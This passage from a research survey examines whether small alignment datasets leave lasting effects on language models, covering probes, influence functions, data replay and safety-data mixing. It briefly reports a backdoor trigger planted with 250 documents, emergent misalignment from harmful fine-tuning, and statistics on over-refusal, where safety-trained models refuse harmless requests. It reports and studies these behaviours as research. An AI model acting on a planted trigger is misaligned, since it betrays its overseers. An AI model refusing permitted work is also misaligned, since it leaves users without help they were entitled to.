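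The researchers next trained the model on all six datasets shuffled together, 30 times over. Nothing in this training rewarded the model for retaining the original order, but the probe still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent creates little pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the training objective. The trigger in the simplified model persisted for the same reason.

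In principle, a model could use such a record to recognize a recently added dataset. After extra fine-tuning, the model could state which of two training stages a person had appeared in with 80% accuracy. It is unknown whether models use this information without that extra training. The experiments covered only models with up to 8 billion weights and used fairly artificial data.

The record was also much fainter for individual training examples. When both stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them, a probe correctly identified which stage had included a particular question only about 60% of the time. Training on the mixed data then removed this record entirely.

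## Can the influence of a small dataset be traced in the finished model?

A probe can show that a model keeps some record of a dataset, but not that the dataset changes how the model behaves. Data attribution tries to measure that effect by estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. With a reliable method, a developer could take a finished model that admits its mistakes and trace that behaviour to the documents responsible, without having trained a control model.

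### Influence as a difference between two models

Influence has a simple definition in terms of retraining. If *m* measures some behaviour, then

influence of *D* = *m*(model trained on everything) − *m*(model trained on everything except *D*).

When *D* is a single example, this is its leave-one-out influence. The control here omits the data, whereas the control for persistence replaces it with ordinary text, and that difference can matter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight slightly and changing the whole data mixture are separate questions, and an estimate for one doesn't answer the others.

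Measuring the influence of every document in a billion-document corpus would take a billion more training runs. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the influence of a few short texts, using models small enough to retrain in about ten hours. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens each. At update 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. The passage described a real person, described an invented person, or consisted of random characters. Control models got no replacement.

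Fifty updates later, models that had seen one prose passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. The test could have detected an effect of the original size for the invented person, but it could easily have missed one for the real person.

The models with no replacement can also be a misleading control. When the altered models were compared with them, the largest effect at the end was on a passage the models had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a drift shared by all the altered models, which is why they compared models given different passages.

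The finished weights were no better a guide to the data's influence. Replacing one text moved them 44% as far from the control's weights as changing the random seed did, and replacing it with random characters moved them as far as replacing it with prose. Yet the altered models and their controls worked almost identically, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of influence on behaviour.

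Random variation between runs makes small effects hard to measure, even when retraining takes little compute. A check on just 50 examples described in *LoRIF* (2026) took 2,550 training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, in a small network that predicts the properties of concrete, the effects of removing single examples were almost invisible in individual runs. Averaging over a very large number of runs showed that the effects were small but real.

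### The influence function

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the finished model alone. Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss *L* over *N* examples. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. The best weights become the θ(ε) that minimize *L*(θ) + ε × ℓ(*z*, θ), where ℓ(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

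∇*L*(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(*z*, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ*).

Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/*N*. The behaviour *m* then changes by

*m*(without *z*) − *m*(with *z*) ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*m*(θ*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ*).

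The example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse curvature converts that push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrain. The behaviour's gradient then determines how much that change affects the behaviour.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the behaviour being measured is θ itself. If the loss on an example with value *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², the best θ is the average of the examples. With 99 examples of value 0 and one of value 10, θ is 0.1. Retraining without the unusual example would give 0, a change of −0.1. The formula estimates this change without retraining. The curvature is 1 and the example's gradient is 0.1 − 10, or −9.9. Dividing by the number of examples, 100, gives −0.099, which is within 1% of the actual change.

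The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that the order of the data doesn't matter. None of these assumptions holds for neural networks. Developers stop training before it converges, the order of the data affects the result, and the loss is almost flat in many directions. If the curvature in some direction is zero, its inverse is infinite.

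The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction and is used with an approximation of *H* that has no negative curvature. In a flat direction, the estimate is then proportional to 1/λ, so it depends heavily on the researcher's choice of λ. Damping also changes what the score estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Bae and colleagues that influence functions in neural networks roughly estimate how the model would change if the example were reweighted while the model stayed near its current weights and predictions, rather than how it would change under leave-one-out retraining.

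### An affordable approximation of the curvature

For a model with a billion weights, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Grosse and colleagues nevertheless applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains.

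EK-FAC first ignores the interactions between layers, so each layer has its own curvature table. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its table still has about 281 trillion entries. The gradient for such a layer is a product of its inputs and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC therefore stores one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the output gradients vary together, and treats the two as independent. Each table has only 16.8 million entries, and inverting the two separately inverts the whole approximation. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along each direction, which requires another 16.8 million numbers.

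Bao and colleagues tested the approximation in a tiny model by comparing its rankings of training examples with those from a much slower calculation. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. EK-FAC scored 0.61, while multiplying the two gradients and ignoring curvature scored 0.22. Because the slower calculation evaluated the same formula, this test did not measure agreement with retraining.

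Computing a gradient for every training text also takes a lot of computation, about as much as training on the whole corpus once more. Grosse and colleagues therefore scored only texts that shared distinctive words with the query, and Bao and colleagues scored only texts with a similar meaning. Such filters work well enough for finding the source of a fact, but they could miss the source of a value. If stories about bookkeeping taught a model to admit its mistakes in medical summaries, a search that starts from a medical summary might discard all of those stories before computing their influence.

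### Why post-training breaks the formula

The derivation assumes that the loss includes the example *z* and that the weights minimize that loss. Neither assumption holds for a pretraining document after post-training, because the finished weights were fit to the post-training data, which doesn't include the document. The derivation therefore doesn't justify using the formula in this case.

Bao and colleagues rebuild it for two stages. They treat fine-tuning as if it minimized

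fine-tuning loss + (α/2) × (distance from the pretrained weights)²,

where α sets how strongly the model stays near its starting point. With one weight, a fine-tuning curvature of *h* and a best fine-tuned value of *a*, the minimum is at

θ(fine-tuned) = (*h* × *a* + α × θ(pretrained)) / (*h* + α).

If a pretraining document moved the pretrained weight by δ, then α/(*h* + α) of that shift remains. With α = 0.01, about 1% remains if *h* is 1, and all of it if *h* is 0. This repeats the lesson of the earlier quadratic example, with the strength of the penalty in place of the number of steps. For a full model, apart from a constant factor, the result is

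influence = ∇*m*(θ(fine-tuned)) · (*H*(fine-tuning) + α*I*)⁻¹ *H*(pretraining)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ(pretrained)),

where *I* is the identity matrix. Read from the right, the document pushes the pretrained weights, the pretraining curvature turns the push into a movement, and the fine-tuning curvature determines how much of the movement is left.

Bao and colleagues add this penalty after training to represent the assumption that fine-tuning changes the weights little. Developers don't train with it. In two pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the weights did change little, by at most 8% of their overall size. But those were older models, and supervised fine-tuning today can use tens of billions of tokens.

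The researchers tested the method on a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights. They asked the model factual questions and looked for training sentences that contained the answers. With light damping, the two-stage formula found these sentences more often than the ordinary formula or a search for shared words did. With heavier damping, its advantage over the ordinary formula was small, and even the best results were far from perfect.

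Even a good match can need interpretation, because the text the method finds may be relevant to a model's mistake without explaining it. In one case, an assistant with 3 billion weights wrongly stated that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but it said they were not a tradition in China and traced a similar cookie to Japan.

A modern pipeline has more than two stages, and each additional stage would add another curvature approximation to the formula. Reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model trains on answers it generated itself. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) notes that attribution methods have mostly covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and proposes one for reinforcement learning, but that method scores the model's own training answers, not documents from an earlier stage.

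### Following the training path

Path-based methods follow the weights through training, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. The simplest is TracIn. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes it as multiplying the gradients of the training example and the test example at several saved checkpoints, weighting each product by the learning rate, and adding the results. A high total means updates on the training example tended to help with the test example at the time. The total doesn't show whether the help lasted, so a training example can score well even if later training completely erased its effect.

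A fuller method also tracks what every later update does to the change. If the model saw *z* at update *s* and training ended after *T* updates, leaving *z* out of that one update changes the final test loss by about

η(*s*) × ∇ℓ(test, θ(*T*)) · [product of (*I* − η(*t*)*H*(*t*)) over later updates *t*] ∇ℓ(*z*, θ(*s*)).

In a model with a single weight, every later update multiplies the effect by 1 − η*h*, as in the quadratic example, so the calculation accounts for forgetting. Each *H*(*t*) can come from the data and objective in use at the time, so a change of training stage causes no special difficulty in principle. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that SOURCE, a 2024 method of this kind by Bae and colleagues, suits multi-stage training and had outperformed influence functions on smaller models. Bao's group couldn't compare it with their own method because no implementation was available.

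In practice, small errors build up along the path. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimated influence with the results of leaving an example out of one update and repeating the rest of the run. They found that the largest avoidable error came from existing methods' assumption of plain gradient descent, which leaves out AdamW's momentum and rescaling of gradients. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results for the two language models they tested, at the highest and lowest learning rates.

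| Model and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled the agreement in most of these runs. The remaining error comes mainly from approximating a curved path with a straight line. In experiments with small image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate and the number of updates remaining. Both would make a small dataset from early pretraining harder to trace, because the learning rate is near its peak then and over a million updates may follow.

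### Influence that changes during training

An ordinary influence function gives each pair of examples one fixed score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that no fixed score can be right, because networks learn in stages and an example that helps in one stage can harm in another.

Their measure of influence uses many slightly different versions of the model that fit the data about equally well. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together across these versions, training on one helps with the other. The method doesn't require computing inverse curvature and works at any point in training.

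It also predicts that influence should peak when a model passes from one stage to the next. At that moment, some of the versions resemble the old stage and some the new one. If a share π belongs to the new stage, the measured covariance between two examples gains an extra term,

π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on the first example) × (difference in loss on the second),

where each difference is between the two stages. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only about 0.01 when 99% of the versions belong to one stage.

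Lee and colleagues tracked the influence of individual training examples in a small linear network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about sparrows. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. Briefly removing an example did the most damage when its estimated influence was at its peak. They also report that in language models, the influence between tokens such as punctuation marks and repeated patterns changed abruptly at points where the models were known to acquire new abilities.

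An influence score calculated from the finished model could be near zero even if the curated documents helped shape an early stage of learning. Comparing scores from different checkpoints doesn't easily solve this problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns that classical influence scores are local to one checkpoint, so a larger score at another checkpoint doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect.

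### Do the scores find the right data?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested influence functions on behaviours whose source they knew. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentence that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. If only the original models learned the construction or fact, the removed sentences were presumably responsible. The researchers then checked whether those sentences were among the ten with the highest influence scores.

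Tracing worked better for some subjects than for others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training examples came from the right set. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best tracing method reached only 30%, while a plain search for shared words found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. The test was favourable because the researchers compared each correct sentence with a matched wrong one, and someone investigating a real model's answer usually has no such pair.

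Many of the apparent errors were reasonable. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee, for example, is useful evidence for "the boy hurt himself". For facts, however, about two-thirds of the top ten results mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. An investigation into why a model is honest might similarly rank many documents about only assistants or only mistakes far above those that connect the two.

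A dataset's influence is harder to trace when its documents reword the same information. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports tests on models fine-tuned on invented facts, so that researchers knew the correct attributions. Attribution got worse when several documents contained the same information and when other documents shared their vocabulary. Thousands of stories that all teach one value have both problems. The decisive evidence was also often in a small part of a document, and averaging over the whole text hid it.

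Retraining experiments give some support to methods that don't use influence functions directly. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, briefly train a model to make a generated text more or less likely, then measure how its predictions of the training passages change. Retraining without the passages whose predictions changed most raised the loss on the generated text more than retraining without those chosen by rival methods. But this test covered only four texts and a corpus of 2 million tokens.

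If different methods picked out the same data, their results would be easier to trust. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, a model's internal activity, a separate model's judgment of meaning, or shared words. For most pairings of different kinds of method, one method's scores for two documents correctly predicted which the other would rank higher at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word-based and meaning-based methods agreed somewhat more.

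Even methods of the same kind could rank a full dataset quite differently. The gradient method also sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although they have no subject in common. The grouping may reflect a real similarity, since both are stock answers about what the assistant can't do. But it matters for alignment data, because a developer who wanted to know where the refusals came from would have to recognize that the method can group the two together.

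### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

A value isn't a particular sentence, and there are countless ways to express it. When a query is one sample answer, influence functions tend to find training texts that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait. The formula becomes

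concept influence = ∇(activity along the trait's direction) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on mixtures of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and ranked every example by its contribution to an "evil" trait. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model worse than training on the whole mixture did. Concept Influence performed better than ordinary influence functions on these tests.

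In a test on real conversations, a much simpler method did best. It runs each training example through the model and measures the activity along the trait's direction, without computing gradients or estimating what training would change. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil instead of 2.3. The method was also 20 times faster. But it failed on some mathematics data whose link to the trait was less obvious, and gradients helped there. So finding data that looks bad may be enough in easy cases, and estimating influence is worth the extra work mainly when the link is hidden.

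*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that influence scores identified fine-tuning examples that raised or lowered misalignment when models trained on them. The most influential examples differed between models, though, and the researchers found no convincing explanation of what made an example influential. A list of documents that shaped one model may therefore be a poor guide to which documents shaped another.

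These experiments traced behaviour to the most recent fine-tuning data, which directly preceded the tests. No long stage of other training had intervened.

### Single documents or whole datasets?

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues that when a training set has billions of examples, removing a single example is unlikely to produce any statistically significant change, so its influence may not be well defined. Speck and Shepard's measurements fit this claim, even though their model is far smaller than any in use. The averaged runs on concrete data are a reason not to take the claim literally, because an effect can exist but be too small to detect in a single run. But a developer has only one finished model, and an effect that appears only in the average of many runs explains little about that model.

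A group of documents can matter even if no single one does. Souly and colleagues' trigger worked with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. For a model trained on 500, removing any one document would presumably change nothing, since the other 499 would be enough. Yet the 500 together account for the whole behaviour, so adding up their individual scores, each nearly zero, would underestimate their influence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also notes that influence functions may miss redundancy within a group.

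In the one-weight model, if 50 of the 100 examples have the value 10 and the rest have the value 0, θ is 5. Removing all 50 would bring it to 0, a change of −5. The estimated influence of removing each one is (5 − 10)/100, or −0.05, and 50 of these add up to only −2.5. In general, the sum falls short of the true change by a fraction equal to the group's share of the data. This error is negligible for a dataset that makes up a thousandth of a percent, so the danger for small datasets comes from thresholds and redundancy.

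Scoring groups also takes less computation than scoring individual documents. *TiKMiX* (2025) adds up gradients over an entire domain of pretraining data to estimate the domain's influence, then uses the result to adjust the mixture. Adding gradients doesn't by itself account for how documents interact. Matlin and colleagues warn that summed document scores don't equal a group effect, and that a broad group can hide documents with opposite effects. For a curated dataset, the natural group is the dataset itself, or a part that the developer might leave out next time.

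Retraining is more practical for a whole dataset than for single examples, because it takes one control model trained without the dataset instead of thousands. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports a check that used 270 models of 67 million weights, each trained with a different group of sentences left out. It also cites evidence that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways, which would let developers test small models in place of large ones. That may work for grammar but not for a value that a small model can't learn or express.

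### Has anyone traced a value to a small pretraining dataset?

The closest case is an experiment on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues (2025), which Matlin and colleagues describe. The experiment used a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text, and influence functions to score each document's contribution to toxic output. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but considerably weakened the model's general language ability.

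The scores for whole documents had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning a targeted set of only about 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The same choice of tokens also worked for larger models, up to a billion weights. This is good evidence that attribution can find pretraining text behind a broad trait. But toxic text is spread throughout the web, and the experiment covered only pretraining.

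*TRACEALIGN* (2025) presents a method for tracing alignment failures to sources in the training data. But no published work appears to have traced a value in a post-trained model to a small dataset used in pretraining and confirmed the result by retraining.

A test of attribution methods could use existing models. Tice and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues, have trained models with and without value-laden documents in pretraining, then put them through the same post-training. The differences between those models show how much the documents contributed. Researchers could give an attribution method only a finished model trained with the documents and its training data, and judge the method by whether it ranks those documents above the billions of tokens around them.

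## How should alignment data be mixed so that it lasts?

A developer can try to preserve a dataset's effect even if they can't trace it. The usual method is replay, which means mixing earlier data into later training. A small amount of replay helps considerably to preserve a model's general knowledge. Far fewer experiments address whether it preserves a value that appeared in only a tiny part of the data.

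### One percent of the old data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much pretraining text a model needs to see again during fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of 12 sources, such as arXiv papers or company emails. Web text made up 0 to 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. In each of 1,500 runs, they took the model at the point where it best predicted unseen text from the new source, and measured its loss on web text. A formula predicted that loss with an average error of about 0.5%:

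*L*(after) = *L*(before) + *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *B* × *p*) × *N*)^α + *E*.

The two *L*s are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. *D* is the number of different fine-tuning tokens available, *N* is the number of model weights, and *p* is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The researchers fitted the constants *A*, *B*, α, β and *E* separately for each source.

In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger. For arXiv papers, *B* is 544 and α is 0.74. With 1% replay, 1 + *Bp* is 6.44, so the model forgets as if it had 6.44 times as many weights. The middle term shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4. With 5% replay, the term shrinks by a factor of about 12.

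Replay doesn't reduce the last term, *E*, which was about 0.05 or 0.06 nats for every source. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, which undoes part of the benefit of lowering the rate. For the smallest model and 30 million arXiv tokens, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 nats without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. For the largest model, the rises are 0.11 and 0.07, so more replay would barely reduce the loss further.

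The replayed text also has to be varied. In a long fine-tuning run with a limited supply of web text, the smallest model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted to them.

All of this concerns the average loss on pretraining text, which barely reflects what happens to a small dataset within it. In the earlier example of 10 million curated tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion, if the loss on the curated documents rose by one nat per token, the average over the corpus would rise by less than a millionth of a nat. Random replay from the corpus would also include very little of the curated data. In one run, about 600,000 replayed tokens had prevented most of the forgetting by the model's best point, but a random sample of that size from the 15 trillion would contain, on average, less than half a curated token. Even 1% replay throughout the 45.2 billion tokens of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning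 would include only about 300 curated tokens, less than a third of one document.

Benchmark averages can hide losses, as in Harmon and colleagues' comparisons. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and 3.6% of its answers on four other tests went from right to wrong while its average score barely changed.

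A developer who wants to keep a small dataset therefore has to replay it deliberately, at its own rate. This takes little extra training. A replay share of *p* requires 1/(1 − *p*) times as many updates to get through the same new data, which is 1% more for a 1% share and 11% more for a 10% share (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, 2026). If the total amount of training is fixed, replay replaces some of the new data. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with replay, the largest loss on another test fell from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5. They ran each version only twice.

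### Replay that the model writes itself

People who fine-tune an open model usually don't have its original training data, but they can have the model generate replay text before the new training begins. Marek and colleagues tested this by pretraining a 205-million-parameter model on web text and then fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on replay text worked about equally well with real web text and with the model's own samples.

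They then taught a hardware description language to a 1-billion-weight Llama chat model. With the same penalty, its scores on three knowledge benchmarks hardly fell, whether the replay text came from the model or from another developer's corpus. Replaying the other corpus with ordinary training instead of the penalty caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had a second new kind of text to learn. Replay also let small models fine-tune quickly at a high learning rate with little forgetting. But, as in their experiment with English and Spanish, it couldn't add capacity to a model that had used nearly all of its capacity during long pretraining.

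Samples like these are unlikely to include rare material. Even a model that reproduced its 15-trillion-token corpus in exactly the right proportions would generate, on average, one 1,000-token curated document in about every 1.5 billion tokens. No published experiment seems to have checked whether self-generated replay preserves a value learned from a small document set. The closest is *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which studies facts rather than values.

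A half-billion-parameter model was trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on biographies of 20,000 more, with 10% replay. The table shows how well the model retained the details of the original 100,000.

| What the model replayed | First token of the answer correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 5% |
| Its own text, written from a generic starting token | 63% | 40% |
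| Its own text, prompted with snippets of the new biographies | 65% | 45% |
| Two real biographies each for half the people | 83% | 60% |
| One real biography for every person | 94% | 78% |

Self-generated replay preserved a good deal, but much less than real data that covered everyone. Text generated from the generic starting token was so repetitive that little remained after the researchers removed duplicates. In a model with 160 million weights, that kind of replay raised first-token accuracy only from 9% to 13%. The test was also easy, because the corpus contained only biographies and each person was about equally common. A curated dataset mixed into web text would appear far less often in what the model generates.

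The fourth row is more encouraging. The model must have got the first token right at least about 66% of the time for people whose biographies were not replayed, even if it answered perfectly about everyone else. Replaying some biographies evidently protected others of the same kind. A developer may therefore not need to replay every document about a value, as long as the replayed ones resemble the rest.

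Replay text helps more when it exercises the behaviour worth keeping. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models, each with 3 or 4 billion weights, on short factual answers. Average scores on five general benchmarks fell by 28 points, largely because the models had begun to answer everything briefly. Replaying text that the models had generated without a prompt reduced the drop to 9 points. Replaying the same number of tokens from the models' own answers to general instructions reduced it to 2.4 points. With someone else's answers to those instructions, the drop was 7.5 points. The researchers did not test safety behaviour.

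The breadth of the replayed data matters as well. In another experiment by Cho and colleagues, a model lost 4.3 points on tests that the replay didn't cover. Replaying one earlier task made almost no difference to this loss, but replaying four prevented it, whether the examples were real or self-generated. All of these were standard benchmark tasks, so the result doesn't show that general replay would protect something as specific as an assistant's habit of reporting its own mistakes.

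### Safety examples in later fine-tuning

To preserve a particular behaviour, then, one would prompt the model for examples of it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) did this for refusals by having four chat models of about 7 or 8 billion weights write safety-related requests and answer them. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, medical questions or everyday reasoning, with these examples as 10% of the data. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of test requests, compared with 6.3% when it was fine-tuned without the examples.

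Most of that gain came from a correction step, in which another model flagged Llama's unsafe answers and the researchers replaced them with safe ones. With the uncorrected answers, the rate was 5.9%, barely better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers instead of correcting them lowered the rate only to 5.0%. The corrected examples were new safety training, since they taught Llama to refuse requests it had previously answered.

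Replay did preserve safe behaviour in OLMo 2, which began with safer answers. Its harmful-answer rate was 0.95% after fine-tuning without safety data, 0.55% with its own uncorrected answers, and 0.60% with the original safety data. A model can apparently preserve its own behaviour this way if that behaviour is already good.

Adding more safety data sometimes made models less safe. When Fang and colleagues increased its share from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of harmful answers on one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. They suspect that the extra data blurred the boundary the model had learned. The choice of data could matter even more than the amount. Using a public safety dataset at the same 10% share raised Llama's average rate of harmful answers to 32%.

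*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary instructions for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Without safety examples, the model's answers scored 2.37 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4. The score fell to 2.16 with 50 randomly chosen examples, 1.48 with 150, 0.64 with 500 and 0.57 with 1,000. So 500 examples, or one for every 40 ordinary instructions, gave most of the benefit. Choosing clear refusals from many categories of harm lowered the score for 150 examples to 1.19. These results roughly agree with Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who found that models gave safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts when about 5% of the training data were refusals, according to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026).

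Harm scores count only unsafe answers, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on refusals of harmful political requests cut its unsafe answers from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous from 2% to 74%. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same trade-off, usually milder, in three models fine-tuned on school mathematics with different shares of safety data.

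Adding harmless examples to safety training data can reduce unnecessary refusals, but it can also let more attacks succeed. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on hard harmful prompts alone with training on those prompts plus an equal number of harmless ones worded like attacks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the harmless prompts cut refusals of ordinary safe requests from about a third to about a sixth, but successful attacks rose from 2.1% to 5.1%.

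*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose refusal data was expanded while the number of general examples stayed fixed. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and unnecessary refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of them, but the model still refused some requests, such as help for a friend in crisis, until more examples of that kind were added. These changes were measured with only 34 test questions.

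In experiments with 256 to 2,048 safety examples, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained only on reasons for declining refused harmless requests less often than models trained on statements of refusal.

General safety data may also miss the behaviour that needs protection. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuning on aligned research examples made models misbehave on privacy questions. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the other data four to one.

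Developers who have a model's original training data can combine it with the model's own answers. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Jupiter-N was trained on new tasks together with some of that data and answers from the unmodified Nemotron model.

### A plan for ten million tokens

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to follow the invented Harbour rule and report its own mistakes before doing anything else. The developer can write up to 10 million tokens. The model's training stages are the same size as those of the larger Olmo 3, with 100 billion tokens of midtraining and 45.2 billion of supervised fine-tuning.

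One reasonable split is 7 million tokens of documents, to convey the value, and 3 million tokens of conversations, to get the model to act on it. Both should explain why the assistant reports its mistakes. The evidence comes from experiments on values, some in large commercial models, but none establishes the best split.

The documents could describe 1,400 situations in five versions each, at about 1,000 tokens per version. The number five comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a half-billion-weight model. When trained on one biography per person, the model gave complete answers to 3% of questions in new wordings. With five biographies per person, it answered 83%. But the experiment tested facts, in a very small model. For a value, varied situations probably matter more than varied wordings, so 3,500 situations in two versions each might work better. The developer should leave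 one field, such as medical summaries, out of the documents and use it for testing.

Under the plan, the model trains on the documents six times during midtraining and four times during supervised fine-tuning. In midtraining they make up 42 million tokens, or 0.04% of the total. The general rule then appears about once every 2.4 million tokens and each situation about once every 3.3 billion. Both frequencies are above the rough thresholds estimated earlier for a model of this size. Feng and colleagues recommend splitting data between stages, though their evidence comes from models with at most 1 billion weights trained on text about music. Minder and colleagues' results favour starting from the first token of pretraining. The plan starts later because the dataset is so small and a matched control would mean repeating the whole pretraining run.

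The four later passes total 28 million tokens, or 0.06% of supervised fine-tuning. The developer could also replay 1% of the midtraining mixture to protect general abilities, but a random 1% would include about 190 of the Harbour documents, compared with 28,000 in the deliberate replay. The 1% figure comes from average losses in models with at most 1.27 billion weights, and no experiment supports 0.06% in particular.

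The conversations make up about 3,000 examples. In half of them, the assistant finds a mistake in its work and reports it. In the other half, the work is correct and the assistant finishes the job. Without the second half, the model might learn to confess to mistakes it hadn't made, much as models trained only on refusals turn away harmless requests. Both halves should use the same formats, so that no incidental feature triggers a confession. This choice is based on research into refusals in models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

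It is unclear whether 3,000 conversations are enough. That is more than Pham and colleagues needed, but only 0.13% of Olmo's 2.25 million prompts, and most of the benefit in their experiment came at shares above 1%. Because they kept the amount of ordinary data fixed, we can't tell whether the number of conversations or their share produced the benefit. The developer could train on the conversations several times and check for overfitting. The developer could also search the rest of the post-training data for assistants that quietly correct their errors, because a few contradictory examples can outweigh many documents.

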